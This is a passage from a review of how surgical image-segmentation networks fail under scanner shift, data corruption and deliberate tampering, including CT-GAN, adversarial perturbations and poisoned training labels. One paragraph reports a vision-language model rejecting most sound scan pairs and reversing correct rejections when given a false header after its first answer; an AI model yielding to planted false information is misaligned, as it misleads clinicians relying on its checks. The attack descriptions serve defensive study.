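The comparison is somewhat uneven. The existing models had access to the collection that supplied the CTs, which may have raised their CT scores and made the drop look larger. IMPACT-Seg had trained on images from the same simulator, though not on the test patients. Real scans are therefore a better test. On 139 real CBCTs, IMPACT-Seg scored 0.842 and the best existing model, NV-Segment-CTMR, scored 0.671. TotalSegmentator scored highest of the three existing models on simulated CBCTs (0.741) but lowest on real ones (0.454). The two tests covered different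 patients and structures, but the reversal suggests that a good score on simulated faults is a poor guide to performance on a real scanner.

The group did not use the pancreatic cancer scans for training, so they provide another test on real images. On the CTs taken to plan treatment, IMPACT-Seg and TotalSegmentator both scored 0.828 for the stomach and bowel. On the CBCTs taken on treatment days, IMPACT-Seg's score fell by 0.093 and TotalSegmentator's by 0.194. A test on CT alone would have shown no difference between them. Some of each drop reflects movement of the bowel between scans and differences in how experts drew the outlines.

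To find out which training data helped, Hémon and colleagues trained four smaller versions of the network, adding one type of image at a time:

| Training data | Dice, simulated CBCT | Dice, real CBCT | Drop from CT, simulated | Drop from CT, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT only | 0.750 | 0.775 | 0.108 | 0.103 |
| + real CBCT | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.096 | 0.085 |
| + simulated CBCT | 0.830 | 0.810 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
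| + MRI | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.033 | 0.071 |

Adding simulated CBCTs cut the drop on simulated scans by almost two thirds, but on real scans the drop shrank only from 0.085 to 0.072. It also raised the share of CBCT images in training from 10% to 45%, so some of the benefit may have come from the higher share alone. Part of the remaining drop on real scans comes from imperfect alignment between each CT and CBCT, which no training data could fix. Even the CT-only version did better on real CBCTs than the existing models, so CBCT training does not explain all of IMPACT-Seg's advantage.

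All of this research comes from radiotherapy, so the five profiles imitate machines that treat cancer, not the mobile scanners common in operating rooms. The simulation also left out beam hardening, in which dense material absorbs the lower-energy X-rays first. This effect contributes to the dark bands around metal, so a network trained on these simulations may perform worse on images of a spine with many screws than the overall scores suggest.

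### MRI

Surgeons use MRI during brain operations mainly to look for tumour they have left behind. *State-of-the-art imaging for glioma surgery* describes a randomised trial of 49 patients in which surgeons removed all the contrast-enhancing tumour from 96% of the patients who had intraoperative MRI and 68% of those who did not. A neural network that outlined the remaining tumour could make these scans quicker to read, but it would have to deal with images that differ from ordinary brain MRI in several ways.

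Field strength is one source of drift. Most hospital MRI scanners have a field of 1.5 or 3 tesla, but some intraoperative models are much weaker. A weaker field makes the image noisier and changes the contrast between tissues. *MR imaging in the low-field* (2025) describes one way researchers have dealt with this, by training a network on a mixture of high-field and low-field scans to segment fetal organs.

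MRI scanners locate a signal by varying the magnetic field across the body, so anything that disturbs the field can shift tissue in the image or erase it. Air disturbs the field where it meets tissue. In an intact head, the effect is strongest near the sinuses and ears. After the surgeon opens the skull, air can also collect around the resection cavity (the hole left by the tumour), where any remaining tumour would be. Intraoperative scans also differ because staff place the receiving coils by hand around the surgical site. According to *Deep Learning-based Intraoperative MRI Reconstruction* (2024), this rules out the standard methods for speeding up brain scans.

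*ReMIND* (Juvekar, Dorent and colleagues, 2024) released scans from 114 patients who had brain tumour surgery. *Image-Based Identification and Localisation of Changes in Intraoperative Brain Tumour Resection* explains that the MRI scans taken before surgery came from many hospitals and scanners, whereas those taken during surgery all came from one 3-tesla machine with one protocol. If a network were trained on the earlier scans and tested on the later ones, both the scanner and the anatomy would differ, so it would be hard to tell which had caused an error. A good result on the later scans would also be weak evidence that the network works on other hospitals' machines.

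Published segmentation scores for MRI taken during surgery are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from scans taken soon after surgery, which also show a cavity and fresh blood, although the skull is closed. Labelled scans of this kind were scarce for years. *DeepEOR* (Zanier, Da Mutten and colleagues, 2022) used scans from 1,053 patients to develop a network for tumours before surgery, but only 72 scans to develop one for use after surgery.

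A later, much larger study, *Segmentation of glioblastomas in early post-operative multi-modal MRI with deep neural networks* (2023), covers 956 patients with glioblastoma, the most aggressive common brain tumour. The networks outlined residual tumour about as well as human experts. However, according to the journal version, they never captured its full extent, because the remnants often lie in fragments around the cavity. For a surgeon looking for a remnant to remove, a network that roughly located every fragment would be more useful than one that outlined the largest piece perfectly.

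Blood causes a different error. Before surgery, a bright rim on a contrast-enhanced scan is usually tumour. Afterwards it may be blood, which can be bright even without contrast agent. This change in what the same appearance means is a concept shift. *Automatic and standardized surgical reporting for central nervous system tumors* (2025) reports that a network distinguished blood from tumour better when it received a second, closely related type of MRI scan. This makes sense if the second scan was taken without contrast agent, since blood would be bright on both scans and enhancing tumour only on one. The paper's cavity network did worse on cavities of mixed brightness.

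Average scores can make the effect of surgery look small. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry*, a 2026 review, gives Dice scores for nnU-Net, a widely used framework that adapts a segmentation network to its training data. The score for contrast-enhancing tumour was 0.82 before surgery and 0.81 afterwards. These scores come from different evaluations, so the 0.01 difference does not measure the effect of surgery. They suggest, though, that a network can perform well on altered anatomy if it has trained on enough examples.

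Most tools that reach surgeons may not have had that training. According to *Assessing Impact of Data Quality in Early Post-Operative Glioblastoma Segmentation*, manufacturers are now equipping navigation systems with software that outlines tumours on preoperative MRI. If a surgeon ran such a tool on a scan taken halfway through the operation, the tool's published accuracy would no longer apply.

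### Ultrasound

Ultrasound images vary more than CT or MRI images because they depend more on the operator. The operator sets the gain, which controls how strongly the machine amplifies the echoes. High gain can turn a dark cyst grey, while low gain can hide a faint tumour edge. If the probe does not make full contact, air blocks the sound and leaves a dark stripe. Pressing harder also changes the image.

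Surgery also changes how the brain looks on ultrasound. The surgeon usually fills the cavity with salt water so that sound can pass through. Water absorbs less sound than brain tissue, so the tissue behind it looks brighter than it should. Clotted blood is often bright as well, and either can look like leftover tumour. People also find these images hard to interpret. In *Navigated intraoperative ultrasound in pediatric brain tumors*, surgeons consulted a neuroradiologist when they could not tell from the ultrasound whether any tumour remained.

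Cepeda, Esteban-Sinovas and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Glioma Segmentation of 2D Intraoperative Ultrasound Images*, measured how well a network coped with different hospitals and machines. Gliomas are tumours that grow from the brain's supporting cells. The group trained nnU-Net on one image from each of 141 patients, using data from several countries and scanner manufacturers, and tested it on three sets of images:

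| Test set | Patients | Median Dice | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 56 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Imperial College, London | 30 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| RESECT-SEG | 23 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The London result shows that the network could work at a hospital it had not trained on. Its much lower score on RESECT-SEG has several possible causes. Those images came from an older machine with more noise and lower resolution, and most of the patients had low-grade tumours, which have blurrier edges. The test also used slices from throughout each tumour, whereas the other two tests used one image per patient. In the group's own test set, that image showed the tumour at its widest. The study cannot separate these effects. Precision, the share of marked pixels that really were tumour, was still 0.84, so the network's main error was missing tumour, as in the threshold example, although its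 scores may have moved for other reasons.

Most of these results describe favourable conditions. For their main dataset, Cepeda and colleagues excluded poor-quality images and everything recorded after tumour removal began. The paper's distance errors are also hard to interpret, because they are probably in pixels rather than the stated millimetres. An average surface error of 8.5 mm with the Dice score of 0.90 would require a roughly round tumour to be about 17 cm across, the length of a whole brain.

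In *Automatic Brain Tumor Segmentation in 2D Intra-Operative Ultrasound Images*, Faanes, Helland and colleagues (2025) tested whether more training data would help. Experts have outlined tumours on far more MRI scans than ultrasound images, so the group aligned patients' MRI scans with their ultrasound and copied the outlines across, which gave them about seven times as many training images. On six test patients, the average Dice score was 0.62 with the additional data and 0.59 without it, not a significant difference. A human annotator, whose outlines an experienced neurosurgeon had checked, scored 0.67.

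Scores differed greatly between large and small areas of tumour, which the averages don't show. Where the tumour covered more than 200 mm² of the image, the best network scored 0.81 and the annotator 0.77. Below 35 mm², the network scored 0.08 and the annotator 0.20. Small errors lower the Dice score sharply in small structures, so the scores for small areas exaggerate the problem somewhat, but a network that scores 0.08 has still found very little. Surgeons also look for these small areas near the end of an operation.

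The group trained and tested the networks only on slices that contained tumour, and the networks marked tumour in 97% to 100% of the test slices. At the end of a successful operation, there may be no tumour left. This is an extreme label shift, and the test could not measure how often the networks would mark tumour in healthy brain. A surgeon who trusted a false mark might remove tissue the patient needs.

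### What broader training data fix

More varied training data help most with the differences in appearance that they include. The smaller IMPACT-Seg networks scored at most 0.22 on MRI when their training data had no MRI. Adding MRI made the network usable on MRI and lowered its scores on CT and CBCT by at most 0.012. The London ultrasound result also suggests that training on images from several hospitals' machines helps a network work at another hospital with good equipment.

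Gaps in the training data still matter. On an outside collection of 253 MRI scans, the full three-dimensional IMPACT-Seg network scored 0.778, while MRSegmentator, an existing model, scored 0.812. Many of these were whole-body scans, which were rare in IMPACT-Seg's training data but common in MRSegmentator's. A manufacturer that wants its software to work on images full of blood and retractors will probably need to train it on such images.

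Adding images helps less if their labels are poor. Faanes and colleagues improved their network by discarding about half of the training slices. It scored 0.45 across 29 patients when trained on every slice, and 0.60 when slices showing less than 200 mm² of tumour were left out. One likely reason is that a small misalignment between MRI and ultrasound can move the outline of a small tumour off the tumour altogether, so the network learns from an outline around healthy brain.

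Large datasets can also repeat one person's judgement many times. Cepeda's network drew the tumour masks for the 1,669 ultrasound images in *BraTioUS*, and a single neurosurgeon then reviewed and corrected them. Other surgeons might place the edges elsewhere. When two research fellows independently outlined ten tumours on preoperative MRI for *ReMIND*, their outlines agreed with a Dice score of 0.922 where the tumour took up contrast agent and 0.864 where it did not. A network trained on one surgeon's outlines learns how that surgeon judges doubtful cases, and adding more images labelled in the same way will not change that.

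Another approach is to train a network for each patient. The 2024 paper on trackerless brain ultrasound describes turning a patient's preoperative MRI into simulated ultrasound images and training a network on them. According to Faanes and colleagues, these networks achieved median Dice scores of 0.84 to 0.87, against roughly 0.59 to 0.72 for a general network. Training takes time and computing power for every patient, and the method works only before the surgeon starts removing tumour, because the MRI used for training shows the brain intact.

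Training cannot restore information that the image never captured. If metal streaks hide the edge of a vertebra, even a well-trained network can only draw the edge where it usually lies. This is often close enough, but it is least reliable in patients with deformed or previously operated spines, whose surgeons most need an accurate outline.

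## Accidental data corruption and the checks for it

Accidental corruption occurs when a fault in the equipment, the software or the information someone entered makes a scan an inaccurate record of the patient. Blood and retractors in a scan are not corruption, because the scan can still be accurate. Many corrupting faults leave the image looking normal, so the surgeon has no obvious reason to distrust the outlines drawn on it.

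### Faulty detectors and probes

The flat detector in a CBCT scanner is a grid of small elements, some of which fail with age. As the detector circles the patient, a dead element gives a wrong value at the same distance from the centre of rotation in every projection, which produces a ring in the reconstructed image. A strong ring is easy to see, but a faint one that crosses the edge of a vertebra can shift the border of the mask without anyone noticing. Slight blur across the whole detector produces no ring, but it softens every edge and so gives the network less information for placing borders.

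An ultrasound machine combines signals from neighbouring elements, so one dead element usually dims and blurs a strip of the image without blanking it. A small vessel in that strip may become too faint for the network to mark, and the operator could easily blame the dim strip on poor contact with the skin.

Staff can find these faults by regularly scanning a phantom, an object of known shape and material, and comparing the result with earlier scans. Phantom tests work well for lasting faults but will miss one that starts halfway through an operation.

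### Reconstruction that erases or invents anatomy

Some reconstruction errors do little damage. Certain MRI methods produce separate images of water and fat, and the software occasionally swaps the two in part of the body. *VIBESegmentator* (2024) examined 40 scans on which two segmentation models agreed unusually poorly, and found this fault in four. The paper's network made only minor errors on those four, along the edges of the swapped areas.

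AI reconstruction can cause a more serious problem by erasing a real lesion from the image. It shortens a scan by taking fewer measurements and using a network to estimate the rest, but many different images can fit the same measurements. Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two neighbouring voxels, and the sum is 10. The true values are 9 and 1, because one voxel contains a small bright lesion. Values of 5 and 5 fit just as well, and a network trained mostly on healthy tissue may produce them, erasing the lesion. Checking the image against the measurement would not reveal the mistake, because the sum is still 10.

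A scan measures y = Ax, where x is the image and A describes the scanner. Any pattern n for which An = 0 can be added to the image or removed from it without changing y. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) uses "hallucination" for false structures that arise when a method wrongly estimates parts of the object that the data don't determine, or don't determine reliably. Antun, Renna and colleagues had argued in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) that deep learning typically makes reconstruction unstable. They proposed testing networks with small structural changes, such as an added tumour.

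*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reprints a knee image from which the reconstruction removed a torn meniscus. The organisers of the second fastMRI challenge, a competition to reconstruct MRI from reduced data, found invented features in many of the best entries, according to *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024). Some entries turned abnormal structures into normal-looking ones. The structural similarity index, a common image-quality score, missed these errors because it averages over the whole image, so a change to a few voxels hardly affects it.

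Human ratings of image quality may not help much either. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) cites a clinical study of accelerated MRI that used Deep Resolve Boost, an AI reconstruction product. Raters judged image quality good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artefacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter. An artefact is not necessarily a false structure, and the faster scanning itself may have caused some of them.

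A segmentation network receives only the finished image, so it cannot mark a tumour that the reconstruction has erased. If the reconstruction has added a false tumour, the network may outline it with high confidence because the shape is present in the image. AI denoising carries the same risk, since the software has to distinguish faint details from noise.

A sensible check is to reconstruct the same measurements with a conventional method and compare the two images. Where they differ, the conventional image is not always right, because it can over-smooth fine structures, as *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) points out. The tutorial also suggests showing a map of doubtful areas beside the image. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) notes that an early method for making such maps requires a demanding decomposition of the matrix A, and that someone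 must then choose a threshold for what counts as a hallucination.

### Missing and reordered slices

A CT scan is often sent as a folder of separate files, one per slice, and some can be lost in transfer. Each remaining slice still looks intact. If the software stacks the slices at a fixed spacing, losing five 1 mm slices from the middle brings the anatomy on either side of the gap 5 mm too close together. Losing slices from the lower end can remove the sacrum, and software that counts vertebrae upwards from it may then start at the wrong bone.

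*QICOM* (2026), an open-source image-quality tool, checks a folder for missing or repeated slice numbers, duplicates, irregular spacing, mixed orientations and slices without a recorded position. It reads only the headers. Slices missing from the end may not leave a gap in the numbering, so the receiving software should also compare the number of slices it received with the number the scanner sent.

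Strict rules can also reject good scans. *Challenges of building medical image datasets for development of deep learning software* (2023) describes some stroke CTs that hospitals had deliberately acquired in two blocks, with different slice thicknesses for the lower and upper head. A check for even spacing would flag these scans even though no data are missing. The flag would still be useful, because the change in thickness can make later registration fail.

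Other checks use the anatomy. Schuhegger (2021), in *Body Part Regression for CT Images*, trained a network to give each CT slice a score that rises from the pelvis to the head. If the scores fall as the slice numbers rise, the stack is probably in reverse order. She reversed 50 test scans, and the software classified the order of every scan correctly. It also returned no body part for a public scan that consisted of one abdominal CT stacked on top of another in reverse order, a useful warning that something is wrong.

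Avelar (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, tested whether software could spot missing anatomy in 60 pairs of chest CT series from a lung-screening trial, with both series in each pair taken from the same examination. He removed slices from an end or the middle, or shifted the range that each series covered, which gave 180 faulty pairs, each displayed in two ways. A simple rule compared how far the data extended and how brightness varied along the body, and rejected pairs that differed by more than 3%. It missed 1 of the 360 faulty views and none of the 48 views of pairs that were already mismatched. The rule needs a second, complete series for comparison, which an operating room may not have.

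Avelar gave the same task to vision-language models, which take both images and text. One of them, Claude Haiku 5.5, caught nearly all the faults but also rejected 55% of the sound pairs when the display aligned the two series. He then supplied a false header describing a faulty pair as complete. The model reversed 2% of its correct rejections when the header came with the image, and 91% when it came after the model's first answer. Adding a sentence that told the model to trust the image reduced the 91% to 1%. Avelar doesn't recommend these models for checking coverage, and a simple geometric rule is the better tool.

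### Wrong spacing and intensity scale

Suppose a CT scan has slices 1.0 mm apart, but its header gives the spacing as 1.25 mm. A structure 80 slices from the first slice is 80 × 1.0 = 80 mm from it, but the software places it 80 × 1.25 = 100 mm away. This 20 mm error is most of the height of a lumbar vertebra. The error grows by 0.25 mm with every slice, so it is too small to notice near the first slice.

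Each cross-section looks normal, but in a side view the spine is a quarter too long. The network may still outline every vertebra well on the stretched scan. As with a registration error, a Dice score against an expert's outline would not reveal the problem.

| Check | Result for the 1.25 mm error |
|---|---|
| Slice count and numbering | Passes, since no slice is missing |
| Patient identity, orientation and intensity range | Passes, since all are correct |
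| Scores for sharpness and noise | Passes, since the pixels are unchanged |
| Header spacing against the positions of adjacent slices | Catches it, unless the positions are wrong too |
| Header spacing against the hospital's protocol | Catches it if the protocol always uses 1.0 mm |
| Schuhegger's anatomical spacing check | Passes for a patient of average proportions |
| Phantom of known length | Catches a fault that affects every scan, but not a one-off |

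The check against slice positions is the simplest of these. *Machine-Learning-Based Multiple Abnormality Prediction with Large-Scale Chest Computed Tomography Volumes* (2020) explains that software can calculate the spacing by subtracting the recorded positions of neighbouring slices. In this example, the result would be 1.0 mm, which contradicts the 1.25 mm in the header. If a conversion program had recalculated the positions from the wrong spacing, both values would be 1.25 mm and the check would miss the error. A comparison with the protocol could then help. In that chest CT collection, 95% of the scans had one of two spacings, so an unusual value would be easy to notice.

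Schuhegger's method compares how quickly the slice scores rise per millimetre with the average for her training scans:

error = |1 − observed slope / expected slope|

Stretching the scan reduces an average patient's slope to 1.0/1.25 = 0.8 of the expected value, an error of 0.20. Because people's bodies differ in length, she set the alarm at 0.28 to avoid flagging any of her validation scans. The wrong spacing would therefore set off the alarm only for a patient with an unusually long trunk, whose slope was already at least 10% below average.

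A wrong intensity scale can be just as hard to see. CT software converts stored numbers to Hounsfield units, on which air is about −1000 and water is 0, using two values from the header:

Hounsfield value = slope × stored number + intercept

With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1024, muscle stored as 1074 should convert to 50 Hounsfield units. If the software skips the conversion, the value stays at 1074, which is in the range for bone. The picture can still look normal because many viewers adjust the brightness automatically, but a network that relies on Hounsfield units may mark muscle as bone. IMPACT-Seg should be unaffected because it rescales every scan, which cancels an error that shifts or multiplies all the values equally.

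Software can catch this fault by checking that the air around the patient is close to −1000 HU. The check needs wider limits on CBCT, where scatter and truncation distort the values.

### Left-right reversal

If a scan is reversed left to right, the network can outline a tumour accurately but show it on the wrong side of the head, which can mislead the surgeon. The error is easy to spot when the liver appears on the wrong side, but harder to spot in scans of the brain, spine or knee, which are nearly symmetrical.

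Glen, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Beware (Surprisingly Common) Left-Right Flips in Your MRI Data*, found reversed scans in every large public collection of brain MRI they examined. The causes included ambiguous headers, faulty conversion programs and wrong entries for the person's position in the scanner. Their check aligns two scans of the same person twice, once as recorded and once with one scan mirrored. If the mirrored version fits better, one of the headers is probably wrong. The check gave the right answer for all 178 people in their test. It doesn't show which of the two scans is wrong, and it misses the error if both are reversed. When Hémon and colleagues audited their training data, they noted a similar limit, that geometry checks pass an image and mask that share a mistake.

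Surgery adds a risk of orientation errors because patients often lie face down or on their side. *TriDFusion (3DF) image viewer* notes that the recorded orientation can be wrong when a patient can't lie in a standard position, for example during an interventional procedure. *A rapid communication from the AAPM Task Group 201*, written for radiotherapy, advises hospitals to test face-down and feet-first positions before first using them, and to place markers asymmetrically on the patient so that a reversal is visible.

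Echopixel, which makes a 3D viewer for planning surgery, has had to correct this type of fault more than once. In February 2018, according to FDA, it told customers that some versions could display imported ultrasound in the wrong orientation. A later FDA recall notice describes left and right being swapped in scans stored as Enhanced Multi-frame DICOM, a format that puts many slices in one file, and lists a wrong surgical plan as a possible result.

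A phantom can test the whole route from scanner to display. Becq, Montigon and colleagues (2026), in *A 3D-printed phantom to validate subject orientation in 3D imaging and recordings*, built a 30 mm cube with letters marking each direction. Their software compares a scan of the cube with all 2³ × 3! = 48 ways of flipping and swapping three axes. In four of the five configurations they tested, the phantom helped them detect and correct orientation problems. The phantom can't detect when someone enters the wrong position for a patient.

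Testing can miss an orientation error if it relies on the wrong score. *MIRTO* (2026) describes a mix-up of the axes in the output of software that finds abnormalities on brain MRI. AUROC for individual voxels fell from 0.936 to 0.616, but AUROC for choosing the right slice stayed at 0.915. A manufacturer that measured only slice selection would have missed the error.

On ordinary X-rays, staff mark the side of the body with a lead letter or a digital label. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* cites the case of a premature baby who died after doctors used an unmarked X-ray and inserted a chest drain on the wrong side. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* notes that markers were wrong or missing more often once radiographers could add them digitally after the exposure.

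### Wrong patient or outdated scan

A scan of the wrong patient looks like any other scan, and the network may segment it perfectly, but the outlines will show someone else's anatomy. An old scan of the right patient can mislead in a similar way if a tumour has grown since.

Scanners usually get the patient's details from a worklist. According to *Workflow Challenges of Enterprise Imaging*, the operator searches for the patient, picks a name or scans a barcode, and the system copies the name, record number, date of birth and sex into the header. If the operator picks the wrong patient, every file has the same wrong details, so a check that the files match each other will pass. Scanning the patient's wristband is safer. The navigation software also has to compare the scan's date and series with the surgical plan to catch an outdated scan.

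Another option is to check the patient's identity from the anatomy in the scan. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* proposes using a neural network to compare a new CT with the patient's earlier ones. This can't work for a patient's first scan, and major surgery or a large weight change could make it less reliable.

### Lossy compression

Lossy compression makes files smaller by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice. Mild compression is usually invisible. At higher levels, compression can blur thin vessels and faint tumour edges, and JPEG can leave a pattern of small square blocks. A network trained on uncompressed images may miss a blurred vessel or mistake the edge of a block for an anatomical boundary.

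DICOM has a header field that records whether an image has undergone lossy compression, so software can reject images that have. The field is lost if someone exports the scan as ordinary picture files and imports it again. In that case, a score for sharpness or blockiness could still detect heavy compression.

### Auto-Seg's input limits

Auto-Seg, from Agada Medical, outlines and labels the pelvis and the thoracic and lumbar vertebrae on CT scans. Spine surgeons use it in an office to plan operations. FDA cleared it in June 2026 for adults without spinal or pelvic implants, according to Innolitics' *Auto-Seg (SO-0012), Spine Auto-Seg (SO-0012)* (2026).

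Excluding scans with implants is sensible because metal hides the bone around it, but this also rules out many patients who need a repeat operation. The company's summary doesn't specify whether the software detects implants or relies on the surgeon to exclude these scans. Agada left scans with implants out of its main test, so the results don't show what would happen if the software processed one.

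The software accepts one patient's CT study at a time, from an encrypted USB drive. This makes it harder to mix up two patients' files, but doesn't prove that the drive holds the right patient's scan. The software's self-tests check that the computer is powerful enough, but not that the scan is sound.

Once the software has outlined the bones, the surgeon identifies the lowest vertebra. The software labels the others from there, and the surgeon confirms the result. A human therefore checks the step where a network can shift a series of labels by one level. This check is weakest when the scan is cut off, because a surgeon who mistakes the fourth lumbar vertebra for the fifth will shift every label. In tests on 181 people, 99.6% of 1,541 vertebral labels were correct. The Dice score for vertebrae was 0.960 in those tests and 0.940 in a second test at four other sites. Surgeons can't edit the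 outlines in Auto-Seg, so they have to reject a bad one or correct it elsewhere.

These steps would not catch the 1.25 mm spacing error. A surgeon could confirm every label and still export a model of the spine that is 25% too long, unless Auto-Seg also compares slice positions, which the summary doesn't mention.

### How often these errors happen

The most detailed figures come from a radiotherapy clinic that used software to look for data errors during treatment planning. In 2016 the clinic found 79 errors, or about 2.3 for every 100 plans, according to *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning*. These included 35 wrong patient identifications, 17 wrong curves for converting CT values to density, 16 missing slices and 3 cases where staff had chosen the wrong CT for planning. In 2017 there were 3 missing slices and 2 wrong curves, but 36 wrong identifications.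 The clinic may have found the technical causes easier to fix than the typing errors behind the wrong identifications.

Estimates for wrong-patient errors in general radiology are much lower. The paper on re-identifying patients cites one hospital where staff misfiled 0.075% of X-rays, and another study that put near misses at 0.002%. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* cites at least 67 errors in 1.7 million examinations at one hospital, or 0.004%. After that hospital began photographing patients during portable X-rays, staff noticed two errors in roughly the first 8,000 X-rays, about six times the earlier rate. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that hospitals miss many of these errors when they have no independent way to check.

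Nobody appears to have published comparable rates of header, side or series errors for image-guided surgery. The risk of using the wrong patient's scan is probably lower when staff scan the patient on the operating table. It may be higher when they import an older MRI from another hospital, because more systems and people have handled the files.

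## Tampering with images, models and software

Someone who deliberately alters a scan can keep its slice count, spacing and patient details correct, so the scan may pass every check for accidental corruption. An attacker could also alter the software that interprets the scan instead of the scan itself. Researchers have altered scans well enough to mislead radiologists, but the real attacks on hospitals that FDA cites disrupted care.

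### Where an attacker could interfere

| Point of attack | Access an attacker needs | What the surgeon would see |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Control of the scanner's computer, for example through a service account | A normal-looking scan with false anatomy |
| Hospital network | A position between two machines that exchange scans without encryption | The same |
| Image archive | A staff login or an unrepaired flaw in the server | The same, though the scanner may still hold the original |
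| Removable media | The drive, and its password if it is encrypted | The same, for the patient whose scan is on the drive |
| Cloud service | An account with the provider, or a breach of its servers | A plausible mask or bone model that doesn't fit the patient |
| Training data | A chance to add or relabel scans before the manufacturer trains the network | Mostly good masks, with errors in particular cases |
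| Model file | Administrator rights on the device | Wrong masks on sound scans |
| Update channel | The manufacturer's signing key, or a device that installs unsigned updates | A routine update, then wrong masks |

An altered file on a USB drive affects one patient, whereas a malicious update could reach every hospital that uses the device. A device's design also affects where the risks are. Auto-Seg reads scans from an encrypted drive, which keeps it off the hospital network, but someone has to keep the drive secure. TESSA builds its bone model on cloud servers, so its safety depends partly on computers outside the hospital.

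### Four kinds of tampering

The most direct kind of tampering is altering the anatomy in an image by adding or removing a tumour or moving an artery. The network then segments the false anatomy, and a surgeon who compares the mask with the scan finds that they match.

An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of slight changes to the voxel values, chosen to make a network fail. The scan looks almost normal but the mask is wrong, so a careful comparison of the two may reveal the problem. These patterns work because a network adds up many small contributions. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Changing every pixel by 0.01, each in the direction that lowers the score, gives:

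10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out. In the earlier threshold example, lowering every score by 1 would cut sensitivity from 84% to 50%.

Poisoned training data corrupt the model before the device exists. If someone changes the labels on some training scans, the network may learn to leave a vessel unmarked whenever a particular feature appears in the image. Tests on ordinary scans would probably miss this, and the manufacturer would then freeze the faulty weights and release them as the official version.

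A model is replaced when someone swaps its file of weights after the manufacturer has properly trained and tested it. The swap could affect every scan. This is the easiest of the four to detect, because the device can compare the file with the one the manufacturer approved.

### The 2019 study of altered CT scans

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed that software could add evidence of lung cancer to a CT scan or remove it. They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other, one to produce false images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The software changed only a small block of the scan, replacing it with tissue that matched the surroundings.

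Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, first read 80 chest CTs without knowing that any had been altered. The researchers had added tumours to 30 of the scans and removed them from another 30. The other 20 were genuine, half of them with cancer. The paper's results section gives average success rates of 99.2% for adding cancer and 95.8% for removing it, while the introduction gives 99% and 94%. The detailed counts suggest that removal worked less well than either figure, because the radiologists still diagnosed cancer in 9 of 90 readings of scans from which the software had removed tumours.

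The group also tested a cancer-screening network that had won a $1 million competition. It diagnosed cancer in all 30 patients whose scans had tumours added. According to the same table, it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours had been erased from their scans, although the text describes the network as completely fooled.

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70% for added cancer and 90% for removed cancer. The warning helped somewhat, but the radiologists also called many genuine findings fake. The group also tried a cruder method, pasting real tumours into ten scans. One of the radiologists identified all ten but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

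This study covered diagnosis and had only three readers. A surgeon who opened a chest to remove a false tumour would find no tumour, but the patient would already have had an unnecessary operation. The group did not test the different task of moving an artery a few millimetres in a navigation scan.

### Detecting altered images

Image-generating software leaves faint traces that a second network can learn to recognise. Each generator leaves different traces, so a detector may fail on images from a generator it was not trained on. In *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a detector on chest CTs altered by one generator and applying it to scans altered by others.

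Their detector cuts each slice into overlapping squares of 64 × 64 pixels and learns how much weight to give each square, and then each slice. Multiplying the two weights produces a map of the areas that most influenced the classification. The paper describes the detector as trained with a single label per scan, genuine or altered, but the first stage also uses the known position of each altered nodule to select slices.

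The detector's AUROC averaged 0.920 over 12 combinations of training and test generators, compared with 0.829 for the best competing method. Its lowest AUROC for any combination was 0.842. The map was less precise, and the overlap between the box drawn from it and the altered region averaged the equivalent of a Dice score of about 0.6. All the scans came from one chest CT collection, and Pontorno and colleagues have not yet tested the method on MRI or other parts of the body.

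The earlier threshold example had an AUROC of 0.92, with sensitivity and specificity both at 84%. If a hospital ran a detector with that performance on 10,000 scans, one of which was altered, it could expect about 1,600 false alarms and would have a 16% chance of missing the altered scan. Such a detector could help an investigator who already suspects a scan, but staff would soon ignore it if it ran on every patient.

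Other groups are working on detecting wholly generated images. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) presents a collection of AI-generated images from 12 generators, covering six types of medical imaging, and reports that its detector outperformed human experts. *The K-Space Signature* (2026) looks for the noise and hardware traces that a real MRI scanner leaves in an image's spatial frequencies, on the theory that a generated volume will lack them. Detectors of this kind may miss a real scan with one altered patch, which is the more likely threat to a patient already in surgery.

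That sort of patch has also become easier to make. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can now add or remove lesions in real scans with image editors that follow written instructions. The group built a benchmark of such edits covering 19 diseases, along with a detector that explains its results.

### Attacks on segmentation

Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, measured how small perturbations to an image change its segmentation mask. They trained a network to outline thyroid nodules on diagnostic ultrasound, then attacked one image for each of 31 test nodules. Their simulated attacker could submit images to the network and see the resulting masks, but had no access to its weights.

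One attack added noise resembling speckle, the natural graininess of ultrasound, near the edge of the nodule. The average Dice score fell from 0.76 to 0.47, although the altered images had a structural similarity of 0.94 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The drop in individual cases ranged from 0.04 to 0.78. The network missed more of the nodule and marked more healthy tissue as nodule. Pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels labelled correctly, fell only from 0.95 to 0.92 because most of each image is background. A second attack, which altered the image's spatial frequencies, reduced the Dice score less, to 0.65, and changed the image more.

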